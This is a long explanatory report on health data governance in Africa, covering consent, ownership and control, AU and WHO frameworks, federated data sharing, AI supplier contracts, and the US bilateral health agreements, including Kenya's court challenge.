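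In 2009, Michelle Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of consent to the use of medical records and found that people who agreed often differed from those who didn't, but in no consistent way. A ministry can't always predict the direction of the resulting error, so it can't apply a standard correction.

A health ministry can avoid much of the undercounting caused by opt-outs by collecting totals separately from patient records. If a clinic includes everyone in its monthly tally, a patient can keep her own record out of the national data bank and still count towards her district's supply of medicines. The ministry could also compare the tally with the data bank to see which illnesses are more common among people who opted out.

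### Whether to ask at all

Public health has long counted people without their consent. From the late 1980s, many African countries tracked HIV by testing blood left over from pregnant women's syphilis tests, after staff had removed the names. Hardly anyone could refuse, so refusals did not bias the results, and for years these figures were the main guide to the epidemic. But because the samples had no names, nobody could tell an infected woman her result. Withholding results became hard to defend once treatment was available, and countries increasingly used data from routine tests, where women do receive their results.

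WHO's 2017 guidelines on the ethics of surveillance hold that people have an obligation to contribute their data when public health needs complete data and proper protections are in place, and that consent is then not ethically required. Another argument for not requiring consent is fairness to the people whom official figures already overlook. They gain the most from a full count, and a consent form is one more step at which they can drop out.

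Defenders of consent reply that a patient's body and history are hers, and that a good purpose doesn't give the state a claim on them. They also make the practical argument that people who feel tricked withdraw. In June 2021 more than a million people in England opted out of sharing their health data after the government announced plans to collect family doctors' records, and the government postponed the scheme. English patients could opt out and keep seeing their doctor. Where patients have no such choice, a worried patient can only lie or stay at home. If she stays at home, she goes untreated and her data isn't collected.

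The case for using patient data without consent is strongest for simple counts that leave the clinic without names, because they carry little risk and refusals would make them less accurate. The case is much weaker for linked individual records, which reveal more and are often unnecessary for a ministry's planning. If the police can get a court order for records that could send someone to prison, neither signed consent nor a public health purpose is adequate protection. WHO recognises this in its guidelines and advises against sharing identifiable data with agencies likely to act against the people concerned.

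### Ubuntu, communities and public opinion

Some African ethicists object that the debate starts from a lone individual guarding her data. Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy often summed up as "I am because we are", starts from people's ties to one another. It can support a duty to contribute data, since one person's record may help to protect another person's child, but it also creates duties for whoever uses the data. A 2024 article in the *Hastings Center Report*, summarised by the Fogarty International Center, proposes that communities help to set research priorities and share power with the users of their data. It also recommends dynamic consent, which suggests that a community's approval is not meant to replace the individual's.

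Community meetings can identify harms that consent forms don't cover, such as damage to a fishing village's reputation. But elders may not speak for young women, and a gay man may have more to fear from his neighbours than from the health ministry. A ministry that consults only village leaders about HIV data will miss the people whom the data puts most at risk. It would also need to talk privately with organisations those people trust, like the groups that objected to biometrics in Kenya.

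In a study published in 2015, Irene Jao and colleagues held detailed discussions with 60 people in Kenya about sharing public health research data. Participants saw benefits but worried about stigma and loss of privacy. For sharing to be fair, they wanted people to know about it and agree beforehand, communities to be involved, and oversight to be independent, accountable and under national rules. The 60 participants can't represent all Kenyans, and they were discussing researchers, whom they may trust more or less than the government.

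The larger survey by Asiedu and colleagues found that 89% of respondents had some concern about AI in health care and 47% were at least moderately concerned, though most said they would trust it. The respondents were an online, well-educated group, and trusting an AI tool with a diagnosis is different from agreeing to let a ministry keep one's health record.

Interviewers in a national household survey could ask people whether they would let the ministry use their clinic records with names removed, and whether their answer would change if the police could see the records. Because such surveys also measure health, the results would show whether people who refuse are sicker than the rest, information that is missing from the opt-out calculation.

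## Who owns and controls health data

A patient's consent, or a law that makes it unnecessary, determines whether a ministry may use her record, but not who stores it, who else can read it or who makes money from it. Custody, access and benefit can each belong to a different party, and they matter at least as much as ownership, though politicians tend to treat all of this as a question of who owns the data.

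### One record and four parties

Suppose a woman has her blood sugar tested at a rural clinic in a country where patients legally own their health data. The clinic's software suggests a diagnosis and saves a record of the visit.

| | What it means | Who has it here |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A legal claim to the record as property | The patient |
| Custody | Storing the record and keeping it safe | The clinic, on a computer in its office |
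| Access | Being able to read, copy or analyse the record | The health ministry, which collects the clinic's records every night |
| Benefit | Gaining from the record's use | The software company, which uses it to improve a product it sells abroad |

In practice, these roles overlap more, since the clinic's staff can read the records they store and the woman benefits from the test. But ownership alone does little for her. She may never have seen her record or heard that the ministry has a copy, and she earns nothing from the company's sales.

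A health ministry can be in the same position. In 2019 Ghana's government signed a contract with Lightwave E-Health Solutions for an electronic record system, which many of the country's hospitals came to use. In October 2025 the health minister, Kwabena Mintah Akandoh, told parliament that the company switched the system off when it wanted something from the state, and that the server was in India (Asante, 2025, *Who owns Lightwave E-Health Solutions?*). The company denied that the server was in India. It said that the data were in Accra, that the ministry alone owned and controlled them, and that the company only licensed its software for the length of the contract (Class FM, *Lightwave E-Healthcare refutes Health Minister’s claims over National E-Health System*).

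Even if the company is right about the server, owning the data didn't keep the hospitals running. MyJoyOnline reports that some hospitals went back to paper records and that the national health insurer's services also went down. According to Onua Online, the minister said the state's access to records had been limited since the contract expired and that he planned to move the country's hospitals and clinics to a new system within four weeks. An analyst who didn't know about the dispute might mistake the missing records for a fall in illness.

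The supplier in this case was local. Asante found that the company register lists the firm's Ghanaian-born founder as its beneficial owner. A ministry can depend as heavily on a local company as on a foreign one if no one else can open the records.

### Rights of control instead of property

Many lawyers would rather give people specific rights over data about them than make them owners of it. Property law works best for things that only one person can use at a time. If someone takes a farmer's cow, she no longer has it, but a company can copy her medical record without taking the original. Ownership would also let a patient who needed bus fare sell her record for a few shillings and lose any say over it, whereas a legal right to see or correct the record usually stays with her after she shares it.

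A health record often describes several people. An infant's HIV infection nearly always reveals the mother's, and the diagnosis is partly the clinician's work. If each of them owned a share of the record, a ministry might need everyone's agreement to count one case.

Treating data as property could even have weakened Ghana's position, because a company holding the data might then have been able to withhold it until paid. In 2014 England's Court of Appeal ruled that a company managing a publisher's subscriber database could not keep the database over unpaid fees. A garage can keep a car until the repair bill is paid, but the judges said this right covers only physical objects. Courts in Ghana, Kenya and Tanzania don't have to follow English rulings, though they often consider them.

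Donrich Thaldar, a South African legal scholar, has argued with colleagues that a research institution can own the copy of a person's genomic data that it generates, while the person keeps their privacy rights. This would at least make clear who may license the data and who must protect it. Others want patients to own their data, because a right to object to its use doesn't entitle them to a share of the profits. A contract can provide that share without ownership, but a single patient lacks the bargaining power to negotiate one.

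The African Union's 2022 data policy tends to favour rights of control. King'ori, Quee and Dorwart note in *The African Union's Data Policy Framework* that the policy asks governments to give individuals at least these rights, and suggests data trusts as an alternative to relying on individuals alone. Trustees of a data trust manage data for a group and have a legal duty to act in its interest. Trustees for the clinic's diabetes patients could refuse the software company access, or demand free test strips in return for it.

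### Continental rules

Africa's one binding treaty on personal data is the Malabo Convention, which the African Union adopted in 2014. It took effect nine years later, once 15 countries had ratified it. By July 2024, 16 of 55 countries had ratified it, including Rwanda, Ghana and Mozambique, according to the African Union's status list (2024). South Africa and Sierra Leone had signed without ratifying, and Kenya and Tanzania had done neither. Youth Democracy Cohort, an advocacy group, puts the number of ratifications at 20 in 2026.

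Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) attributes the slow progress partly to the treaty's design, which combines data protection with cybersecurity and electronic transactions, subjects that most governments legislate on separately. The slow progress matters less because, according to CIPESA's *Towards Regulation of App Based Health Data in Africa*, at least 44 African countries have their own data protection laws.

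The treaty requires its members to prohibit the processing of health data, with exceptions that include statistics in the public interest. According to Digital Policy Alert's *African Union adopted Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection*, the treaty also allows personal data to go to a country outside the African Union only if that country protects privacy adequately or the national data protection authority approves.

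The African Union's *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022) is broader but not binding. It describes data sovereignty as the view that a state should protect and control data generated in, or passing through, its internet infrastructure, so the definition depends on where data travel rather than whom they describe. A "weak" version relies on companies to protect data and stresses individuals' rights, while a "strong" one puts the state in charge and stresses national security. The framework also compares three approaches to transfers abroad: few prior conditions, as in the United States; free movement once set safeguards are in place, as in the European Union; and government approval with domestic storage, as in China and Russia.

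On 22 October 2026 Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, announced that member states had validated the African Continental Health Data Governance Framework, meaning that government representatives had agreed on its content, subject to amendments. According to allAfrica's *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026), Africa CDC will now finalise the text, and the African Union is likely to consider it in 2027. The original plan was to put it to heads of state in February 2026 (allAfrica's *Africa Sets Course to Strengthen and Harmonise Health Data Governance*).

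| | Status | What it means for health data |
|---|---|---|
| Malabo Convention (2014) | In force since 2023, binding on countries that ratify it | General ban on processing, with exceptions, and limits on transfers |
| AU Data Policy Framework (2022) | Endorsed, not binding | Advice on national laws, storage and transfers |
| Health Data Governance Framework | Validated in October 2026, not yet final or binding | Common safeguards and a federated system for sharing |

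Even after adoption, the health framework will mainly guide countries as they write their own laws. CIPESA lists "active consent" among its principles. If this meant that patients had to explicitly agree to every use of their data for planning, national figures could become as skewed as those of the Canadian stroke registry.

### Federated sharing step by step

The health framework proposes a federated approach, in which countries share information without giving up control of their systems. Africa CDC's announcement left out the technical details, but such systems generally work like this:

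1. The countries agree on definitions and a data format, so that "confirmed cholera" means the same thing everywhere.
2. Each country keeps its patient records on servers that it controls.
3. An approved user, such as an epidemiologist at Africa CDC, writes a query asking how many people had confirmed cholera in each border district last month.
4. Officials in each country approve or refuse the query.
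5. The query runs on each national server, and no patient record leaves.
6. Each country checks its results for small numbers that could identify someone, then sends back the totals.
7. The epidemiologist combines them.

If one country reports 400 cases and its neighbour reports 300, an epidemiologist can count 700 cases in total without seeing any patient records. But if 50 people sought treatment in both countries, only 650 were ill, and she can't tell this from the totals. She would have to match patients across the two countries, for example by using scrambled identity numbers, and the countries may not use compatible ones.

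A federated system has no central copy of everyone's records, so one theft or one careless foreign partner can do less damage. But its results can still expose individuals. Suppose a user asks how many HIV patients a clinic has and gets 31, then asks how many it has apart from women in their fifties and gets 30. Both numbers pass a rule that hides counts below five, but subtracting one from the other shows that one woman in her fifties has HIV. Officials can guard against this only by comparing each query with earlier ones or by having the system add small random errors to its answers.

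Countries can train a shared AI model without pooling their health records. Each country trains the model on its own records, either in turn or in parallel, and sends back the changes to the model's internal numbers. These changes can still reveal information about the records, and researchers have sometimes reconstructed individual training examples from them.

Federation does not protect patients from their own government. Local police can access the records of a clinic for gay men as easily as before, because the records are still on a server in the same country. A government can also refuse a query about an outbreak it wants to hide.

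In August 2026, WHO launched a separate system, the Regional Health Data Hub, for the 47 countries of its African Region. The hub combines data from national and regional systems and uses AI for forecasting. WHO says that countries keep sovereignty over their data (allAfrica's *WHO Launches Africa Health Data Hub for 47 Countries* (2026)). In 2025, its member states were reviewing draft rules for the hub (WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Progress report on Regional Data Hub* (2025)). Unless WHO and Africa CDC coordinate, ministries may have to prepare the same figures for both under different rules.

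### Tanzania's dependence on outside money and technology

Tanzania shows how a country can own its health data and still rely on others to produce them. Its health ministry uses DHIS2, software developed by a team at the University of Oslo. *Who controls Tanzania's health data?* (Takwa, 2026) reports the developers' position that each country runs its own copy, owns its data and decides whether to give the global team access. A separate government programme to improve the use of health data grew out of work by the Gates Foundation and PATH, an American non-profit that helps run the programme.

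Using foreign-funded software doesn't give foreigners control of the data. Dependence on foreign money is harder to avoid. In 2026 the United States promised more than $1.3 billion for Tanzania's health sector over five years and Tanzania committed $1.8 billion, so the United States would provide about 42% of the total. At the signing, Tanzania's health minister stressed that the agreement did not provide for sending laboratory specimens to the United States. His assurance concerned blood and tissue, but Takwa points out that information can be just as sensitive.

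Many African countries rely on partners to manage or analyse their health data, according to Transform Health, a coalition that helped develop the continental framework. In Kenya, about 74% of research funding comes from abroad, according to Omelo in *Inside the fight to reclaim Africa's data and knowledge*. When the United States cancelled the Demographic and Health Surveys, new research projects lost access to the archive.

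Tanzania has a data protection law, but officials have to apply it together with procurement contracts, cloud terms and donor agreements, as HabariLeo's *Tanzania yaingia mjadala udhibiti taarifa za afya* (2026) notes. A law may give the ministry control of a database while a support contract gives the supplier's engineers the only administrator password. Rwanda's firmer rule requires organisations to keep personal data in the country unless they are authorised to store them abroad.

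In July 2026 Emmanuel Tayari, the Tanzanian health ministry's deputy permanent secretary, warned that the country risked "digital colonialism" if others stored or used its health data without adequate national control. He proposed keeping the data in Tanzania, requiring official approval for health AI and training Tanzanians to build it (The Citizen's *Tanzania steps up AI drive in healthcare amid data privacy push*). He also complained that AI systems learn mostly from European and American information because Tanzanian experts publish too little. Keeping data in the country conflicts with making AI systems learn more from Tanzanian information unless Tanzania can train or adapt models itself, because foreign developers can't train models on data they don't receive.

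### What contracts with AI suppliers allow

African governments rarely publish their contracts with AI suppliers, so it is hard to know how many allow the supplier to train on patient data, though suppliers' standard terms give some idea. Since March 2023, OpenAI's default has been not to train on data from organisations that build on its models unless they opt in. For its consumer chatbot, the default has been to train on users' conversations unless they opt out. A clinical officer who pasted a patient's notes into a personal account could therefore expose them to training, even if the ministry's contract forbids it.

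The details of a contract matter as much as its main promise. A contract that lets a supplier use data "to improve its services" may also let it train models on them. A ban that covers only personal data may leave out records without names. Clinicians who reject an AI suggestion also give the company valuable information about where its model went wrong. Deleting a record doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

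A ban on training AI with patient records is sometimes the wrong choice. A tool that misinterprets Swahili descriptions of pain will probably improve only if someone trains it on such descriptions. A ministry could allow training on records without names and ask for something in return, such as free use of the improved model and proof that it works better for Tanzanian patients. The ministry has more bargaining power before it signs an agreement than after every clinic depends on the tool.

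Some protections are useful whatever a government decides about training. DataGuidance reports that the African Union's 2022 framework recommends standard contract terms for public bodies that use cloud services, including rights to access, retrieve and delete their data, and rules that make it easier to switch providers. Ghana's dispute shows why contracts should cover retrieval from the start. The ministry should also practise retrieving its data once a year by loading an exported copy into another system and checking that the totals match.

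### The arguments over sovereignty

Supporters of data sovereignty compare health data to minerals, which foreign companies have long extracted from Africa while keeping most of the profit. *Lessons from Nigeria and Kenya on Digital Colonialism in AI Health Messaging* (Addie and McNealy, 2025) makes this comparison and argues that countries with a colonial past may need stronger protection than rich countries do. It also criticizes the African Union's 2022 framework as too weak because nobody can enforce it.

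The most serious objection to data sovereignty is that a state can claim data in its people's name without asking them. Tanzania's government has been pressing Maasai herders to leave the Ngorongoro Conservation Area, although it describes the moves as voluntary. Human Rights Watch reported in 2024 that the authorities had cut back health services and schools there. Moving the herders' health records from a foreign server to a government one would increase Tanzania's sovereignty, but the herders might reasonably prefer the foreign server.

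The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of indigenous researchers and activists, published a partial reply in 2019, the CARE principles, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. In Ngorongoro, they would mean that health data should help the Maasai who live there, that Maasai institutions should have a say in how the data are used, that data users should show how this use benefits the community, and that the community's own view of harm should count. The San code of research ethics applies similar ideas.

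CARE is harder to apply in Africa than in Canada or New Zealand because many African governments reject the idea that some of their citizens are indigenous and others aren't. The principles also don't settle who speaks for a community, and they have no legal force unless a law or contract adopts them. Addie and McNealy suggest requiring a period of community consultation before anyone deploys a health AI tool. This would be more enforceable and wouldn't depend on indigenous status.

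Cost is another objection to storing data locally. Sierra Leone's medicine-allocation system runs on a server that costs $30 a month, while even a modest national data centre costs millions of dollars, needs reliable power and can burn down. The African Union acknowledges that cloud services are cheaper than building and running a data centre, and warns that hoarded data can go to waste. Local storage also doesn't guarantee control, because American law has since 2018 allowed the authorities to demand data that American companies control, even when the server is abroad.

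It is sensible to be selective about which data must stay in the country. According to King'ori and colleagues, the 2022 framework supports sovereignty in general but warns against broad requirements to store data at home. A ministry could keep named HIV records in the country and put monthly malaria totals on a foreign cloud. It could also encrypt its foreign backups and keep the keys. Encryption protects stored records but helps less with an AI tool, because most current systems can analyse only unencrypted text.

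Restrictions on sharing health data across borders can also lead to deaths in an epidemic. If an outbreak starts with 50 cases and doubles every five days, a ten-day wait for permission to share data means that officials in the neighbouring country learn of it when there are already 200 cases. Differing national rules also make cross-border research harder, as Edward and colleagues (2026) complain in *Africa Has The Science. Now It Needs To Govern Its Health Data*. They see a role for the African Medicines Agency in promoting common standards, but 22 African Union members have yet to ratify its treaty.

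Governments have reasons to hesitate to share health data. When scientists in Botswana and South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of countries banned travellers from southern Africa. Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa CDC, says "Health sovereignty does not mean isolation" (ReliefWeb). Federated sharing could support that position if countries approve a few outbreak queries in advance, so that no official has to sign off during an emergency. In November 2026, Africa CDC launched a group of legal experts to help countries remove legal obstacles to emergency response, according to allAfrica's *Africa CDC Launches Health Law and Preparedness Consortium* (2026).

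### National control and errors in the data

National control of health data does not make the data representative. If a health ministry moves its records from a server in Dublin to one in Dodoma, the records still leave out the same people.

Tanzania has several thousand public health facilities. By October 2026 it had connected 222 of them to a shared digital records system, according to The Citizen's *Government connects 222 public health facilities to digital records system*. SciDev.Net's *Paper records slow Tanzania’s digital health push* reports on a study of six Tanzanian facilities, which found that infrastructure failures and a lack of skills were slowing the switch from paper. The connected facilities are probably better equipped than the rest, so the ministry could fully control their data and still know little about patients elsewhere.

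Control of health data affects who can find and correct errors. If a supplier keeps the chest X-rays and gives the ministry only its software's results, the ministry can't rerun the images through an updated version of the software or ask an expert to read them.

A federated system could help by letting analysts ask each country for a table comparing the software's classifications with laboratory results, not only for the number of people the software flagged. These tables contain what analysts need to correct the totals, and no patient's record has to cross a border. Outsiders would still have to trust each country to choose its test sample at random.

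Governments can also use control of health data to hide errors. Tanzania stopped publishing its COVID-19 figures for about a year, starting in May 2020. For part of 2018 and 2019, its law made it a crime to publish statistics that discredited official ones. The surveys that exposed inflated vaccination figures in GAVI's programme were useful because health ministries could not simply overrule them. A country that wants both sovereignty and accurate data could give its universities and statistical office a legal right to examine the ministry's records, under the same confidentiality rules as ministry staff.

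People can sometimes explain patterns in their own health data that analysts cannot. If recorded clinic visits in Ngorongoro fell by half, the cause might be better health, families moving away or a closed dispensary. The Maasai who still live there would know which, but someone would have to show them the figures and ask.

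## Health data in aid agreements with the United States

Tanzania's health agreement with the United States is one of 36 that the State Department has negotiated from a standard template since late 2025. The United States offers money for medicines, health workers and data systems, and the partner government agrees to spend more of its own money and to share data. Kenya was the first to sign, and a year later its High Court declared the agreement void.

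### The America First Global Health Strategy

The agreements carry out the America First Global Health Strategy, which the Trump administration published in September 2025 after dismantling USAID. They run from 2026 to 2030, during which American funding falls and partner countries are supposed to spend more of their own money on health, according to KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026). Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements* lists 36 countries, 25 of them African. American funding under 18 of the agreements will be 59% below its 2024 level by 2030, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Administration Agreements Reshape Global Health Funding* (2026).

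*Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test* (Munga and Mosero, 2026) explains how the money depends on the data. At first the United States keeps paying in full for the medicines, tests and frontline workers it already funds. Governments then gradually take over these costs and must meet targets for their own spending, for services and for health outcomes. American officials check progress against the targets before releasing the next instalment, so they need figures from the country's health systems. They also want early warning of outbreaks. *US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* (African Business, 2026) notes that the United States no longer gets such information through WHO, which it left in January 2026.

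The penalties for missing a spending target vary by country. If Kenya spent $10 million less than it had promised, the United States would cut its own funding by $10 million. For the same shortfall in Uganda, it would cut $20 million. Public Citizen's *“America First” Global Health Agreements*, which compares nine agreements with the template, found no clear reason for such differences.

Outsiders struggle to compare the agreements' terms because the State Department has published few of the texts. In March 2026 it posted five agreements, including Kenya's, and took them down within days, according to Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026).

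### What Kenya agreed to share

Kenya's deal consists of two documents. In the 37-page *Cooperation Framework* (2025), the United States pledged $1.6 billion over five years and Kenya $850 million. The second document, a data-sharing agreement, covers access to health data. Kenya's health minister, Aden Duale, made it public on 8 December 2025, four days after the signing, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *List of Conditions U.S. Must Meet in New Health Deal with Kenya*.

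The data agreement does not specify which systems the United States could reach, but the two governments promised to write a "named list" of them, with the data, users and reports allowed for each. Pulse Kenya's *Is Kenya giving away health data to the U.S.?* (2025) lists systems that the framework would improve, including KenyaEMR (electronic medical records), TIBU (tuberculosis), the national disease surveillance system and the system that tracks medical supplies. These are obvious candidates for the named list, but a plan to upgrade them doesn't give anyone access to them. Munga and Mosero read the agreement more broadly, as opening up surveillance, medical-record and warehouse systems and covering genetic data on pathogens.

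Kenya was to provide "aggregate-level data from aggregate systems, dashboards, and reporting tools", according to the agreement as quoted in The Standard's *Kenya to share only aggregate health data with U.S. under Sh323bn deal*. It would also issue login credentials "where appropriate", according to People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7-year data sharing agreement*. An American official who logged in to a dashboard and saw 212 new HIV diagnoses in a county would learn nothing about any one patient, but a login to the medical records would let her open patients' files. The agreement rules out sharing individual data only "to the maximum extent practical", so patients' privacy depends heavily on which systems the logins open.

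Kenya's terms were still much better than the American template, which Bass, in *US Demands Log-In Credentials for Other Countries' Health Data Systems*, describes.

| | American template | Kenya's data agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How long | 25 years | 7 years |
| Whose law | American law only | Kenyan law prevails in a conflict |
| If the arrangement breaks down | The United States keeps access for 10 years after termination | Kenya may restrict access if the United States cuts funding |

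The data-sharing terms would have lasted seven years from the signing, until December 2032, about two years beyond the planned American funding. Kenya would have remained the sole owner of the data. Publications would have needed Kenyan co-authors, and the United States would have had to report any data breach.

Sources disagree about how far Kenyan law applied. JURIST's *Kenya’s Health Data Deal With the US* (2026), a commentary by the human rights researcher Shirley Genga, calls the clause that gives Kenyan law priority "a win for Kenya". Human Rights Watch found that Kenyan law covered only information shared for audits. They probably differ because Human Rights Watch was assessing the main framework, and the broader clause is in the data agreement.

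Enforcing the clause would have been harder. Obadha (2025), in *US-Kenya health deal*, reports that, by its own terms, the data agreement is not an "international agreement" and creates no rights or obligations under international or local law. Even if the law favored Kenya, there might therefore have been no court that could apply it to the United States.

The framework also let American auditors inspect records at up to 5% of health facilities, chosen at random. Checking a clinic's totals requires comparing them with the registers they come from, so auditors would presumably have seen entries about individual patients. Kenya's data protection regulator had to agree before anyone shared audit information.

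### The separate agreement on specimens

The United States has also asked its partners for specimens, such as blood samples containing a new virus, and for the genetic sequences obtained from them. Companies can use these to develop tests and vaccines. The template agreement for sharing specimens has a term of 25 years. According to Human Rights Watch, a leaked draft would let the American government pass specimens to up to ten other American organisations. If a vaccine resulted, the country that supplied the specimen would get priority only after American needs had been met, and it would not be guaranteed a supply.

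Kenya's government said it had not signed a specimen agreement. It would share data on request if its regulators approved and the data concerned US-supported work, according to Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*. However, the framework allowed for a specimen agreement later, according to JURIST's *HRW*.

The two agreements were easy to confuse. Two days before the signing, the whistleblower Nelson Amenya posted what appeared to be the American model for a specimen agreement and warned that it would open Kenya's entire health database to the United States under American law. Much of the early alarm was therefore about terms that Kenya did not accept, although nobody outside the government could have known that until it released the text.

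Other countries did sign specimen agreements. Public Citizen (2026) reviewed seven and found few changes to the template's weak promises about sharing the benefits.

### The case in the Kenyan courts

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | Kenya and the United States sign the framework in Washington |
| 11 December 2025 | The High Court suspends data sharing |
| 19 December 2025 | The High Court suspends the whole framework |
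| 12 May 2026 | The Court of Appeal lifts the suspension |
| October 2026 | The Court of Appeal gives its reasons |
| 8 December 2026 | The High Court annuls the framework and the data agreement |

The challengers included Okiya Omtatah, a senator and veteran litigant, and the Consumers Federation of Kenya. They argued that the government had consulted neither the public nor parliament, even though the framework committed Kenya to spending $850 million. They also said that the deal violated the constitutional right to privacy and Kenya's laws on data protection and digital health. Munga and Mosero think the last of these arguments has some force, because the Digital Health Act requires health data to stay in Kenya except in a few situations, such as medical travel, and routine sharing with a foreign government does not appear to be one of them. (This is the same Act that the High Court declared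 unconstitutional in 2024 and the government still applies.)

Critics' other main complaint was that Kenya would lose control of the data. Maleche and colleagues accept that the agreement allowed the United States to use the data only for the framework's purposes. But those purposes included surveillance, analytics, reporting and emergency response, and Kenya had no clear way to check how American officials used the data or whether they had deleted them. Genga adds that the agreement did not mention AI, although an AI model can retain what it learned from data after access ends, and can help identify people in data without names.

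How serious these risks were depends on what Kenya would have sent. African Business suggests that the Trump administration wants health data for American technology companies to train AI. County totals would be of little use for that, since training a diagnostic model requires individual cases. Totals also reveal little about individuals unless the numbers are small. The fears about AI training and privacy would be much more realistic if the data included patient-level records.

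American officials said repeatedly that they would not get such records. In December 2025 the State Department said that only epidemiological data, without personal identifiers, would be shared, and that the data belonged to Kenya's government (allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025)). Susan Burns, who then headed the American embassy in Nairobi, said in The Standard's *Suspect health deal* that the two countries had data agreements before this one. In November 2026 another American envoy, Carla Benini, said that patient data under the deal were anonymised (The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026)).

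These assurances differ slightly. A total contains no individual records, whereas "anonymised patient data" could mean a file with one row for each patient. Benini may have been speaking loosely. But a record that counts as de-identified under Kenya's 2025 regulations may still be traceable to a patient, so the wording could matter a great deal to a woman with HIV.

The Court of Appeal was more concerned about treatment. The government argued that stopping the framework would threaten programmes serving about 1.4 million Kenyans, and that interrupted treatment could lead to drug-resistant HIV and tuberculosis. The challengers replied that the government had already increased its own health funding. The three judges sided with the government, writing that patients who relied on the framework for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment might be "irredeemably impacted" and that some could die,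 according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). They ruled only on whether the deal could go ahead in the meantime, and left its legality to the High Court.

On 8 December 2026 Judge Patricia Nyaundi ruled that the process leading to both agreements had violated Article 10 of the constitution, which requires public participation, transparency and accountability. She declared both agreements void with immediate effect. According to KELIN, the Kenyan legal organisation that Maleche directs, the court called the deal "not a treaty but a binding bilateral agreement" and said the executive could not commit Kenyans to it without meaningful public participation.

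KELIN reported the outcome before the court had released its full judgment. Neither its account nor the same-day reports, Channel Africa's *Kenyan court declares $1.6 bln US health pact unconstitutional* and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), mention a ruling on privacy or an appeal. Unless the full judgment addresses the question, the court has not decided whether sharing these data would violate patients' rights. If it has not, the government could presumably consult the public and then sign much the same terms again.

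The attorney general and the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner asked the judge to suspend her ruling for 30 days, and she refused. Maleche and colleagues had wanted the commissioner's office to play a central part in scrutinising such agreements. The office took the government's side on the delay, but it may have been worried about patients, so its request doesn't prove that it would have scrutinised the agreements poorly.

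The Court of Appeal's worry about patients applies again. The judgment removes the agreement under which the United States had promised to pay for HIV medicines, though it does not stop the country from paying for them.

### Countries that refused, delayed or bargained

| Country | Outcome | Stated reasons or notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Turned down $109 million | Concerns about data privacy and specimens |
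| Zimbabwe | Walked away from $367 million | No guaranteed access to resulting medicines, and no American data in return |
| Zambia | Held out, then signed on 8 October 2026 | Objected to the data clauses, among other terms |
| Uganda | Signed | Data sharing must follow Ugandan law, but American officials may make unannounced visits to clinics |
| Lesotho | Signed | Removed the penalty for failing to share specimens |
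| Rwanda | Signed | Data sharing for 25 years |

The sums for Ghana and Zimbabwe come from the physician and writer Céline Gounder. Zimbabwe gave the fullest explanation. Nick Mangwana, a senior information official, said his country would have supplied "the raw materials for scientific discovery" with no assurance that its people could get the resulting vaccines or treatments. The United States had also declined to share its own epidemiological data.

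Zambia's dispute was partly about mining. A draft of its health agreement depended on a second, unpublished agreement. The New York Times reported that this second agreement would require changes to how Zambia governs its minerals. According to Human Rights Watch, a leaked memo to the American secretary of state discussed showing a willingness to "publicly take support away from Zambia on a massive scale". The Center for Global Development reported that talks had stalled over access to mining. The final terms may differ from the draft, but the memo is strong evidence that American negotiators were prepared to use health aid as leverage for something other than health.

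The agreements tied health data to money for medicines, so a government that refused had to find the money elsewhere or leave patients without treatment. Alberto Lemma of the think tank ODI Global told African Business that African countries lose nothing by keeping their data, because they stay where they were before, but that would be true only if the agreements covered data alone. He makes a better suggestion that African governments negotiate together and ask for access to AI tools, lower prices and research partnerships in return for their data.

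Countries had room to bargain, since most of those whose terms Public Citizen could check had shortened the 25-year data agreement, usually to between five and ten years. Gounder notes that the countries that pushed back had stronger courts, data protection laws or civil society groups. A data protection law can't be the whole explanation, since 44 African countries had one by the end of 2025 and most of them signed or were still negotiating. Secrecy probably weakened the position of every country negotiating with the United States, because a minister who didn't know that Kenya had obtained seven years could more easily believe that 25 was the only offer.

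### How targets could change what clinics count

A funder can influence a country's health statistics by paying for some results and not others, even if no patient's name leaves the country. The targets and money in the agreements are documented, but their effect on what clinics record is still an inference, because the agreements are too new for anyone to have measured it.

The Kenyan framework gives priority to HIV, tuberculosis, malaria, polio, maternal and child health, and outbreaks. The United States planned to spend $175 million on Kenya's data systems. A nurse who has an hour at the end of the month to complete her registers will probably start with the HIV figures if the next instalment of money depends on them. High blood pressure and diabetes could then look rarer than they are, and an AI model trained on the records would repeat the error in its forecasts.

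The inflated vaccination reports under GAVI's payments are a reason to take this seriously. But some of the imbalance predates this strategy, because American aid had long concentrated on HIV and malaria. The new agreements might reduce it, because they aim to replace separate reporting systems for each disease with one national system. Kenya planned to extend digital records to more than 4,000 public and faith-based facilities by 2028, and the records could include diabetes as easily as HIV.

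A badly chosen target can also reward a clinic for finding fewer sick people. The template's targets for new HIV diagnoses among children fall each year. Public Citizen, drawing on an analysis by the AIDS research foundation amfAR, points out that better testing could increase diagnoses. Suppose 1,000 children in a district have undiagnosed HIV, clinics find 600 of them, and the target for the next year is 540.

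| The next year | Children with undiagnosed HIV | Share found | Diagnoses | Target met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention and testing both improve | 900 | 80% | 720 | No |
| Testing gets worse | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | Yes |

The template also sorted people with HIV into only two age groups, under and over 12 months. A ministry that reported only these groups could not tell whether infections were rising among teenage girls or among men in their forties. All nine countries that Public Citizen examined changed the template's indicators. Uganda restored more detailed age groups, for example, and Ethiopia and Nigeria added health insurance coverage. Governments can therefore protect the figures they need for planning if they notice what is missing before they sign.

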